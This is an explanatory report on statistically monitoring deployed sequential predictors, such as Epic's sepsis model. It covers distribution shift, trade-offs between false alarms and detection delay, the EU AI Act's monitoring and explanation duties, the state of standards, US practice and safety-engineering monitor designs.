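# Monitoring Sequential Predictors in High-Risk AI: Explainability and Robustness Requirements and the Statistical Methods Proposed to Meet Them

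## Sequential predictors and how they fail in use

A sequential predictor is a system that issues a prediction at each step from the data received so far. For example, a hospital early-warning score recalculates a patient's risk of deteriorating as pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results arrive. Other examples are software that forecasts a diabetic person's glucose from a sensor under the skin and a credit model that assesses applicants one after another. The operator can later score each prediction against its outcome, meaning what happened to the patient or borrower. Regulators of high-risk systems increasingly ask for a monitor, which is a procedure that checks a running predictor and raises an alarm when evidence of failure is strong enough.

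Suppose a hospital's model makes 50 yes-or-no predictions a day, one per patient, about whether the patient will deteriorate. Normally 10% are wrong, or five a day. The hospital has declared a tolerated error rate of 15%, or seven to eight a day. Then something changes, nobody notices, and the error rate rises to 25%, or twelve to thirteen a day. The screens on the ward look the same as before. A clinician who catches one mistake learns very little, because the model also made mistakes when its error rate was 10%, so detecting the change requires measuring the error rate over many patients.

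### Why a test before release does not settle later performance

The hospital's 10% comes from testing the model on cases that its developers kept out of training. Such a figure depends on the assumption that new cases come independently from the same distribution as the training data, as Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) explain in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses P₀ for the fixed distribution that all the calibration data come from, and Pₜ for the distribution of the case at step t of live use. Pₜ may differ from P₀ and from one step to the next. A larger test would give a more precise estimate of the error rate under P₀ but no information about Pₜ.

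In hospitals, Pₜ changes over time. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) attributes this to evolving clinical practice, revised diagnostic criteria, demographic change and pandemics, and cites studies in which most clinical models lost substantial effectiveness within years of deployment. The loss can also be small. Ötles (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, followed a model for hospital-acquired infections through 26,864 live hospital encounters from July 2020 to June 2021 and found that it performed only slightly worse than it had when tested on the previous year's records. Most of the gap came from changes in how the hospital's systems accessed, extracted and transformed the data, rather than from changes in the patients, even though the study period fell in the middle of the COVID-19 pandemic.

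### What changes after release

A distribution shift is a change in the process that generates the data. The joint distribution of the inputs X and the outcome Y factors as P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X), and either factor can change. An input shift, also called covariate shift, changes P(X), the mix of cases the predictor sees. A relationship shift, usually called concept shift, changes P(Y | X), the way outcomes depend on inputs.

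An input shift can raise the overall error rate even when the model and the relationship between patients' data and their outcomes stay the same. Suppose the hospital's model errs on 5% of routine patients and 30% of complex ones. With 20% complex patients, the overall error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. At 40% complex patients it reaches the tolerated 15%, and at 80% it reaches 25%. A relationship shift could produce the same 25% with the original mix of patients if errors on routine patients rose from 5% to about 24%, but it would need quite a different remedy.

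Inputs shifted a lot in the first months of COVID-19. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts from a widely used model for sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs, in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. Between the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%, while daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained of too many. The study did not measure accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker.

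*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) gives a hypothetical example of a relationship shift. A model predicts dangerously low blood pressure, partly from a patient's medication history. The hospital then adopts new guidelines for treating low blood pressure, so the same medication history now precedes different blood pressures, but the model still relies on the old association.

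A predictor can fail because its input measurements are wrong, even when neither the patients nor the medicine has changed. *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, a notice from the FDA, the US medical-device regulator, concerns certain FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors that gave readings below the wearer's true glucose, which can lead people to eat too much carbohydrate or skip insulin. By 7 January 2026 the manufacturer, Abbott, had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault, according to FOX 4 News (2026). A glucose forecaster that used these readings would carry the error into its forecasts. If its operator then scored the forecasts against later readings from the same sensor, they could still look accurate.

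Using a predictor can also change the outcome it predicts. In the blood-pressure example, a warning appears, staff give fluids, and the pressure never drops. The record then shows a false warning, even though the warning may have been correct, so a predictor that works well can look as if it is failing. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) try to correct this measurement problem in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*.

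Many shifts do no damage, and it is hard to tell by eye which ones will. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and tested it on altered ones. Moving the digit within the frame looks to a person like the mildest alteration, but it was the only one that consistently reduced the network's accuracy. Podkopaev and Ramdas call a shift harmful if it raises the error rate, or another chosen measure of loss, by more than a margin fixed in advance, and benign otherwise. The hospital's margin is five percentage points.

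### The Epic sepsis model at Michigan Medicine

In 2018, Epic Systems, a US vendor of health-record software, released the sepsis model that flooded nurses with alerts in 2020. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model recalculated a score for each patient every 15 minutes. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked it against records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, covering 27,697 adults and 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019. They defined sepsis by federal surveillance criteria, or by diagnostic codes backed by clinical signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction.

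Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but they measured 0.63 at Michigan.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations, or 7%. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations but missed two thirds of the sepsis cases (1,709). Only 843 of the flags, about 12%, were correct, so staff would have had to evaluate eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not already given timely antibiotics.

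The gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures came largely from different definitions of the outcome. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognized. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, said Epic's analysis was not wrong; the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently.

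The best-known failure of a deployed clinical predictor arose because the definition of sepsis was a poor fit from the first day, and it did not depend on any shift over time. A monitor that compared each month's error rate with the previous month's might never have raised an alarm. Comparing the error rate with a fixed tolerated rate might have caught the problem, if the hospital scored the predictions against a sound definition of sepsis.

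These figures are historical because they describe version 1 of the model as it ran in 2018 and 2019. Other evaluations also found that version weak. One was *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), which studied two county emergency departments. A comparison of nine hospitals, summarized in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model performed worse where sepsis, multiple illnesses and cancer were more common.

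In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses a different type of algorithm that each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it in live use across 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, and it outperformed version 1 at every site. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. However, the alerts were live, so they may have prompted the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to define sepsis. The study also had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still running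 version 1.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the first of these problems by hiding the scores from clinicians. Across 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. They looked for week-by-week decline over less than six months and found none.

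Whether a model is scored per stay or per prediction matters as much as the definition. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) scored version 2 both ways on 31,951 hospitalizations at Tufts Medicine, near Boston. Using the highest score from each stay gave an AUROC of 0.86. Judging each hourly prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours gave an AUROC of 0.62 and about 24 false alerts for every true one. Tufts had not tuned the model to its own patients, and the per-prediction AUROC at the four sites with tuned models was higher, at 0.75 to 0.86 over a four-hour horizon. Still, clinicians receive alerts one at a time, so the per-stay figure can overstate how well a sequential predictor performs in use.

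### Late outcomes

This scoring requires known outcomes. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of how organizations run such systems, finds that outcomes are often delayed, costly or unavailable. If the hospital predicted survival to 30 days, it would make 1,500 predictions after the change before the first outcome reflected it. At a 25% error rate, 375 of those predictions would be wrong, compared with 150 at the old rate.

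*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) demonstrates the effect with a simulated classifier that handles 300 cases a day and a detector that fires when precision, the share of positive predictions that prove correct, drops by more than 5%. The detector fired soon after performance began to fall when outcomes were known instantly, but it never fired before the simulation ended when outcomes were delayed by months to years, as is realistic in mental health care. Operators who cannot wait for outcomes tend to monitor the inputs instead, but *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that input measures track real loss of performance only weakly.

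### Exchangeable data

Many monitoring methods depend on whether observations are exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect their joint probability. For example, each of the hospital's 500 predictions over ten days can be marked 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was right. If the marks are exchangeable, every arrangement of the same number of errors is equally probable. If the error rate instead jumps from 10% to 25% after day five, one expects about 25 errors in the first half and 62 in the second, a split that random shuffling would almost never produce. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable observations need not be independent. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable, even though each card dealt changes the odds on the next.

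A departure from exchangeability is evidence of change, which may or may not be harmful. For example, a flu season can alter a model's inputs while its error rate stays at 10%. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore object to raising an alarm at every departure from a constant distribution, since unnecessary alarms cause delay and expense. Testing exchangeability can also miss a consistently poor model, because a model that has been wrong 25% of the time since installation can produce perfectly exchangeable errors. However, the test doesn't require a tolerated error rate, and it can run on inputs alone while the outcomes are still missing.

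### False alarms and detection delay

A false alarm occurs when a monitor raises an alarm although the monitored condition still holds. For the hospital, the condition is an error rate of at most 15%. The monitor's alarms concern the sepsis model itself and are separate from the model's mistaken alerts, which are wrong predictions about patients. Detection delay is the time, or the number of predictions, between a harmful change and the alarm. The average run length is the expected number of predictions before a false alarm when nothing has changed.

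Consider a crude monitor that counts each day's errors among the 50 predictions and raises an alarm when the count reaches some threshold. Suppose that outcomes arrive the same day and that errors are independent. The binomial distribution then gives these averages:

| Errors in one day that trigger the alarm | Wait for a false alarm at the normal 10% | Wait for a false alarm at the tolerated 15% | Detection delay after a rise to 25% |
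|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41 days | 5 days | 1.2 days |
| 12 | 311 days | 16 days | 1.6 days |
| 14 | 9.6 years | 76 days | 2.8 days |
| 16 | 156 years | 1.4 years | 6.1 days |

The average run length in the first row is about 2,040 predictions. Each step down the table reduces false alarms but delays detection. If the error rate jumps to 25%, the threshold in the last row takes only about five days longer to detect the change than the one in the first. But if the rate rose only to 20%, still above what the hospital accepts, a threshold of 10 would catch it in about two days and a threshold of 16 in about a month. The third column shows that a threshold that seems sensible at the normal error rate can produce a false alarm every week or two when the model is running at the edge of what the hospital allows.

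Monitors that accumulate evidence across days offer a better trade-off between false alarms and delay, but for any given method, requiring stronger evidence still means a longer wait. Feng and colleagues describe the usual compromise of capping the false-alarm rate and then minimizing the delay. In their simulation of the blood-pressure model, with the false-alarm rate set at 0.05 for each chart, the alarm came five patients after the change.

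### Two senses of explanation

People who ask for explainable AI may mean either of two things. A clinician at the bedside wants to know why the model gave a particular output, such as a patient's high score. Common methods explain the score by assigning a share of it to each input, such as a raised lactate level or the patient's age. The team that receives a monitor's alarm wants to know why the model's performance changed. The explanation will be an event, such as a new treatment guideline, a different mix of patients or a fault in the data feed.

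The main purpose of monitoring is to find out why performance changed, because the right repair depends on the cause. For example, retraining the model does not fix a faulty sensor. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* recommends identifying both the source of the shift and its effect on performance before responding.

Explanations of single outputs do not provide that knowledge. Feng and colleagues discuss the proposal to chart how much importance a model assigns to each variable over time. A rise in the chart means that the inputs have moved toward values to which the model gives more weight. The chart does not show whether the variable has become a worse predictor of the outcome. Similarly, if the hospital's laboratory installs a new analyzer that reads every lactate level too high, the explanations will correctly attribute higher scores to lactate but will not identify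 the analyzer's error. A sudden run of such explanations across the ward might still prompt someone to check with the laboratory.

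## What regulators and safety engineers require

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets out duties to explain individual outputs and to investigate failures. These duties appear in different articles and fall on different parties, and most concern systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. The provider is the body that develops such a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the body that uses it. If a company sells its model to a hospital, the company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. A hospital that builds a model and runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer.

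A system can count as high-risk under either of two annexes to the Act. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as judging whether people are creditworthy. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, including those on medical devices. A system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent assessment before sale. The credit model falls under Annex III, while the hospital model and the glucose forecaster would normally fall under Annex I. The annex determines when the duties start and whether an affected person can demand an explanation.

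### Who owes what under the AI Act

The table follows the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act.

| Article | Who owes the duty | What it means for a running predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Provider | Review risks over the whole life of the system, using monitoring data |
| 12, record-keeping | Provider | Build the system so that it logs relevant events automatically |
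| 13, transparency | Provider | Make the output interpretable to the deployer and state the expected accuracy |
| 14, human oversight | Provider, through design; deployer, through staffing | Enable people to notice unexpected performance, override outputs and stop the system |
| 15, accuracy and robustness | Provider | Reach an appropriate level and perform consistently throughout the lifecycle |
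| 26(5), monitoring in use | Deployer | Monitor operation as the instructions direct, and suspend use if the system presents a risk |
| 72, post-market monitoring | Provider | Collect and analyze performance data for as long as the system is in use |
| 73, serious incidents | Provider | Report to the authorities within fixed deadlines |
| 86, individual explanation | Deployer | Explain a decision to the person it affects |

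Article 9 comes closest to the idea of a tolerated error rate. The provider must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. A limit of 15% wrong predictions would qualify. This testing must take place before the system goes on the market, and the rule does not require anyone to apply the same limit to the live system. After release, the provider must continue to review risks under Article 9, which means evaluating new risks found in monitoring data and judging the remaining risk acceptable.

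Article 15 covers live performance, since it requires the system to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle, but it doesn't mention distribution shift. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that, in machine learning, robustness against non-malicious disturbances often concerns such shifts, for example after a hospital upgrades its X-ray machine. On that reading, a predictor whose error rate climbs from 10% to 25% after such an upgrade has a robustness problem, even though the model hasn't changed.

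The same paper treats feedback loops, in which a model's outputs influence later data, as another source of shift. Article 15's specific rule on feedback loops covers only systems that continue to learn after release. It does not cover a fixed model whose warnings prompt staff to prevent the predicted event.

Under Article 13, the provider must give the deployer instructions that state the level of accuracy it tested the system against, the metrics it used and any foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy. They must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider whose system produces no explanations could argue that it has nothing to describe, though it would still have to show that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately.

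The logs that Article 12 requires must support post-market monitoring and the deployer's monitoring. The Act prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, and leaves the provider to decide what other systems log. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. That minimum is long enough to check a model that predicts deterioration within a day. But if an operator kept the logs of a credit model that predicts default within two years for only six months, it would delete each prediction 18 months before the two-year period ended and the prediction could be fully checked.

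Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a design that lets human overseers detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance" and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The deployer must appoint overseers with the competence, training and authority for the task. In a hospital, one overseer sees too few patients to notice a rise in the error rate, and so needs error counts from the whole hospital.

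Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the quality of those instructions is decisive. A hospital must compare predictions with outcomes every week if the instructions require it. If they only require staff to report malfunctions, the provider may never learn of a slow rise in the error rate. A deployer that has reason to think the system may present a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. In EU product law, presenting a risk means posing a danger beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the intended purpose.

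Article 72 places the heavier duty on the provider, who must "actively and systematically" collect and analyze performance data and use them to check that the system still complies. But the provider usually does not hold the outcome data. The company that sold the hospital its model, for example, does not know which patients deteriorated. The Act refers to data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26(5) requires deployers to inform providers "where relevant", but neither passage clearly obliges the hospital to send outcomes regularly. A provider that wants to compute an error rate will have to secure the data by contract.

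Article 73 applies once harm has occurred or is suspected. The provider must report a serious incident immediately after establishing a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. For medical devices, the AI Act's reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental-rights law, because device law has its own system for reporting injuries. A statistical alarm is not in itself a serious incident, since the hospital's monitor could show an error rate of 25% without anyone having traced an injury to the errors.

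Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A rejected loan applicant could use this right, but a patient could not use it against a model that is classified as high-risk only because it is a medical device.

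The duties to find out why a system failed are less well known. Under Article 20, a provider that learns its system presents a risk must immediately investigate the causes, together with the deployer that reported it. Article 73 requires an investigation after a serious incident and prohibits the provider from altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before informing the authorities. A provider that retrained its model and overwrote the old version before informing them could breach that rule.

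### Why the Act contains no numerical threshold

Articles 13 and 15 set no numerical thresholds for explainability, accuracy or robustness. They require "sufficient" transparency, "appropriate" accuracy, and as much resilience to errors and faults "as possible". The exact figures in these provisions are reporting deadlines and retention periods. The Act also does not specify a false-alarm rate, a detection delay or how often a provider must look at the data. Article 72 requires only that monitoring be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

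One reason for this design is that no single figure would suit every use. An error rate of 15% may be acceptable for a ward alert that a nurse then checks but intolerable for a device that doses insulin by itself. The Act leaves measurement to others, and Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

Because of this flexibility, a provider and an authority can disagree about the same data. Suppose the provider declares an error rate of 10%, and the hospital then finds 60 errors in 500 predictions, or 12%. If the true rate were still 10% and errors were independent, chance alone would produce 60 or more errors about 8% of the time. The Act does not determine whether this result is a departure from the declared accuracy, how many more predictions the hospital should collect before deciding, or whether a true rate of 12% would matter. The operator has to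 answer these questions in writing before the data arrive, because answers chosen afterwards are easy to adjust to suit a preferred conclusion.

### When the duties start

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I systems. Shortly before the first date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. According to its preamble, the EU postponed the requirements because the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late.

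Every provider must write a monitoring plan as part of its technical documentation. The Commission was originally required to adopt a binding template for this plan by February 2026, but under the same regulation it must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. According to the preamble, this gives providers room to fit monitoring to their own organization. However, providers of Annex III systems may see the template only three months before their duties begin.

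For medical devices and other Annex I products, the requirements could still shrink. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text, includes a new power for the Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. The power does not cover Article 72, but providers may build the monitoring that article requires into the monitoring system that product law already requires.

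### Systems already in use

Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that reached the market before the new start dates, unless their design changes significantly afterward. According to the preamble in the Official Journal of the European Union, the exemption covers the type and model, so a company that lawfully sells one copy before the start date can keep selling copies without new duties or certification as long as the design stays the same. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

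The exemption depends on whether a predictor's design has changed, but a predictor can deteriorate while its design stays the same. An old model that nobody has updated is the most likely to have drifted from current practice, yet it stays exempt.

The rule may even discourage companies from repairing failing models, because retraining a model on recent records could count as a significant change and end the exemption. That risk depends largely on how authorities interpret "significant change". The Commission is preparing guidelines on the closely related concept of "substantial modification", according to IPEX, the platform the EU's parliaments use to exchange information. Its list also includes guidelines on serious incidents and post-market monitoring.

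### Articles 72 and 73 before December 2027

The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 and the duties of providers and deployers in Articles 16 to 27. Articles 72, 73 and 86 are in Chapter IX, so the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 still applies to them. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a tracker of digital regulation, lists monitoring and incident reporting as in force since that day for providers of Annex I products. The original Act had delayed the Annex I classification "and the corresponding obligations" until August 2027. The amendment drops that phrase, so these obligations began earlier for those providers.

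The tracker's reading of the dates is sound, but the duties have very little practical effect so far. Article 72 requires providers to check compliance with requirements that do not yet apply, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have also been postponed. The exemption in Article 111(2) also covers the whole Act. A company that sells a high-risk system today therefore does not have to monitor it under Article 72 unless the company significantly changes the design after the start date or the system is intended for public authorities. For systems intended for public authorities, the company has until 2030 to comply.

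An authority might reply that the legislature deliberately moved the other dates but not these, so these must have some effect. The authority would still have to find a provider that the exemption does not cover. Meanwhile, the hospital's supplier still has monitoring duties, because EU medical-device law has its own rules on surveillance after sale.

### The state of the technical standards

Standards are meant to supply the detail that the Act lacks. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, logging, accuracy, robustness and quality management. A provider that follows a harmonized standard gets a presumption of conformity, so an authority must prove that the system breaks the law. The presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the Official Journal.

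Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, reports that the quality management standard, EN 18286, which covers providers' procedures for post-market monitoring, had been published by July 2026. The standards on risk management (prEN 18228), logging, transparency and human oversight were still in draft. ISO/IEC 42001, an older international standard for managing AI, cannot be used in their place because the Commission considers that its goals and definitions do not match the Act's.

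iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, the draft standard on logging, lists 28 May 2026 as the start of its formal enquiry, when national bodies comment, and 30 May 2027 as its planned publication date. The events that a log can record under the draft include changes in prediction accuracy and in measures of data quality. Where harm could be irreversible, the operator would have to keep logs until the harm can be identified and attributed, which may be much longer than the Act's six months.

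Standards work on accuracy and robustness, the subjects that matter most for a statistical monitor, is less advanced. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, titles prEN 18229-2 "Accuracy and robustness" and dates the draft January 2027. The entry's abstract describes a standard on transparency, and Portail Qualité lists the same number under that title, so the drafters may have reorganized the series. Either way, providers have no finished European standard for measuring robustness in use, and the high-risk rules begin in a year.

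### Practice in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, and its expectations for monitoring come from sector regulators. For medical devices, the FDA published a draft guidance in January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It recommends that manufacturers relying on monitoring to control risk include a monitoring plan in their application for authorization. The plan should explain how they will detect, investigate and correct changes in performance, and how they will inform users. The draft is not binding and treats monitoring as one possible safeguard, whereas Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires it of every provider within its scope.

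In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use. Its questions covered suitable metrics, sources of data after release, and what should trigger a closer look at a device. The AI Act leaves these same matters open. The FDA presented the request as a way to gather views, not to set new expectations.

In 2011 two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on model risk (SR 11-7 in the Federal Reserve's numbering). They asked banks to compare a model's forecasts with actual outcomes and to determine whether any significant difference came from something the model left out, another error in its specification, or chance.

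For models that forecast years ahead, SR 11-7 also called on banks to use early-warning measures, starting soon after the model enters use, in addition to eventually comparing forecasts with outcomes. Like the AI Act, the guidance let each institution decide how much error was acceptable. Supervisors can replace such guidance without new legislation, so a bank should check that the 2011 wording is still current before relying on it.

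The bank guidance is closer than the AI Act to how a statistician would describe monitoring, because it treats chance as one of the explanations a bank must rule out. But the guidance serves the bank and its supervisor, while Article 86 of the AI Act gives the borrower a right to an explanation.

### Why safety engineers worry about persistent failures

Safety engineers start from a deadline, the time between a fault and the harm it can cause. In IEC 61508, the general standard on functional safety for electrical and electronic systems, this period is called the process safety time. In systems that must act continuously or often, the time needed to detect a fault plus the time needed to reach a safe state must be shorter than the process safety time:

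T(detect) + T(react) < T(harm)

Suppose the hospital decides it can tolerate a 25% error rate for seven days and needs one day to switch the ward back to manual scoring. The monitor then has six days to raise an alarm. With the simple daily error count, the average delay before an alarm is 6.1 days at a threshold of 16, which is too slow, and 2.8 days at a threshold of 14, which looks comfortably fast enough.

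A safety case needs the probability that a monitor meets its deadline as well as its mean delay. A test for a broken wire takes a fixed time, but the time taken to detect a raised error rate varies because evidence has to accumulate. At an error rate of 25%, the threshold of 14 fails to raise an alarm within six days about 7% of the time, and the threshold of 16 fails about 34% of the time. A threshold of 12 fails only about 0.3% of the time, but at the tolerated error rate of 15% it would give a false alarm every 16 days.

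A deadline of days makes sense only if a single wrong prediction rarely causes harm. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, defend this assumption for much of industry. They note that machine-learning models seldom exceed 99% accuracy, yet most of their errors lead to no accident because engineers design systems without single points of failure, so that no component can cause a disaster by failing alone. Harm requires a second failure at the same time, which becomes more likely the longer the model keeps failing.

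Suppose that a wrong prediction at the hospital causes harm only when a nurse's separate check also fails, and that the check fails 2% of the time, whether or not the model is right. At the normal rate of five wrong predictions a day, harm occurs about once in ten days. At 12.5 a day, it occurs about once in four days. If the increase goes unnoticed for 30 days, the hospital should expect 4.5 more cases of harm than usual. If a monitor catches it within three days, the hospital should expect fewer than 0.5 extra cases.

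The argument depends on two assumptions that the hospital would have to check. The first is that a second safeguard exists. If nobody examines a patient whom the model has marked as safe, each missed warning can do harm by itself, and a monitor of error rates will detect the problem too late for that patient. The second is that the safeguards fail independently. Nurses who have learned to trust the model may check less carefully when it shows a low score. If their check failed 20% of the time when the model was wrong, both safeguards would fail together 2.5 times a day after the change, instead of once every four days. Automation bias, which Article 14 mentions as something to be aware of, therefore directly affects the safety calculation.

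### A monitor on three time scales

Kaakai and Raffi propose a monitor that runs beside the model and examines its inputs, outputs and, where accessible, internal states over three periods. They begin with a safety property, a condition that must hold at every step from start-up onward. The simplest such property is that the model's output at time t, ŷ(t), lies in V, the set of outputs that the engineers regard as valid.

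The present-time part checks the current step and raises an alarm as soon as the output leaves V. The near-past part looks for patterns across a window of recent steps, such as an output that begins to oscillate while staying within its limits. The near-future part extrapolates the recent trend and warns if the output is likely to leave V within the next few steps.

In the hospital, a present-time check could reject a blood-pressure reading that no living patient could have. A near-past check would count errors over the last several hundred predictions, where the rise from 10% to 25% would appear. A near-future check might use weekly error rates of 10%, 11% and 13% to predict that the rate will soon pass 15%. Three rising values are weak evidence of a trend, however, because with 350 predictions a week and a true rate of 10%, chance alone typically moves the weekly figure by about 1.6 percentage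 points.

Kaakai and Raffi tested the present-time part at the carmaker Renault, where a model judges from photographs whether the welds on a rear axle are sound. They had found that the model performed much worse when images were too dark, too bright or too blurred, so their monitor checked brightness and blur. The French testing institute LNE then evaluated the monitor on 11,000 images. It caught between 90% and 100% of the degraded images, depending on the type of degradation. Between 21% and 32% of its alarms were false, which Kaakai and Raffi acknowledge is too many.

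These figures measure how well the monitor recognizes poor images. They don't show how many of the model's errors on welds it would catch, since the model can also make an error on a sharp, well-lit photograph. Kaakai and Raffi gave no results for the near-past and near-future parts, which were still in development, although their argument about persistent failures implies that the near-past part is the most important.

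Two of Kaakai and Raffi's design principles apply to any monitor. It should not share a cause of failure with the model it checks, and it should not itself endanger the system. A monitor violates the first principle if it scores glucose forecasts against readings from the same faulty sensor that the model uses, and the second if it shuts down a ward's warnings at every false alarm. They also separate the online monitor, which reacts within the running system, from an offline one, which uses collected data to detect input shifts and relationship shifts. A controller combines the model's output with the monitor's to produce a safe output, which may come from a fallback.

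Standards bodies have not yet turned such designs into firm requirements for AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, describes several, including a supervising function that keeps an AI component within safe limits and a detector that switches control to a simpler backup, but it is a technical report and imposes no requirements. A successor series on functional safety and AI, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité. Until it appears, engineers can apply the general rule on detection and reaction times but have to work out how a statistical alarm satisfies it.

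### Do explanation duties protect people?

Supporters of explanation duties can argue that an explanation shows an affected person what to contest. A loan applicant who learns that the bank's system relied on an income of €20,000 can produce a payslip showing €40,000. A duty to explain may also lead a provider to examine its system's decisions before anyone complains, because it expects to have to account for them.

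Critics reply that an explanation can make a bad output more convincing. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that current methods cannot reliably justify an individual prediction to a clinician or patient, and that thorough validation of the model is a better safeguard. Showing how much each input contributed to a score doesn't establish that the score is right, but a busy reader may assume it does.

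*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a faulty model. In the experiment, 457 US clinicians diagnosed the cause of acute respiratory failure in short written cases. Unaided, they were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. With image-based explanations added, some of which highlighted irrelevant features, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the unaided level. The 2.2-point difference between the two conditions could be due to chance. The experiment tested only one style of explanation on short cases, so other designs might do better, but the result is evidence against the assumption that an overseer who sees an explanation will catch the model's mistakes.

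Defenders of the Act's vague wording can argue that no accepted scale of explainability exists, so a numerical threshold would reward whatever is easiest to measure, and that a nurse, a loan applicant and an auditor need different explanations. Critics can object that a provider may add a panel of colored bars and call the output interpretable without ever testing whether it helps anyone make better decisions. Articles 13 and 14 do not expressly require such a test.

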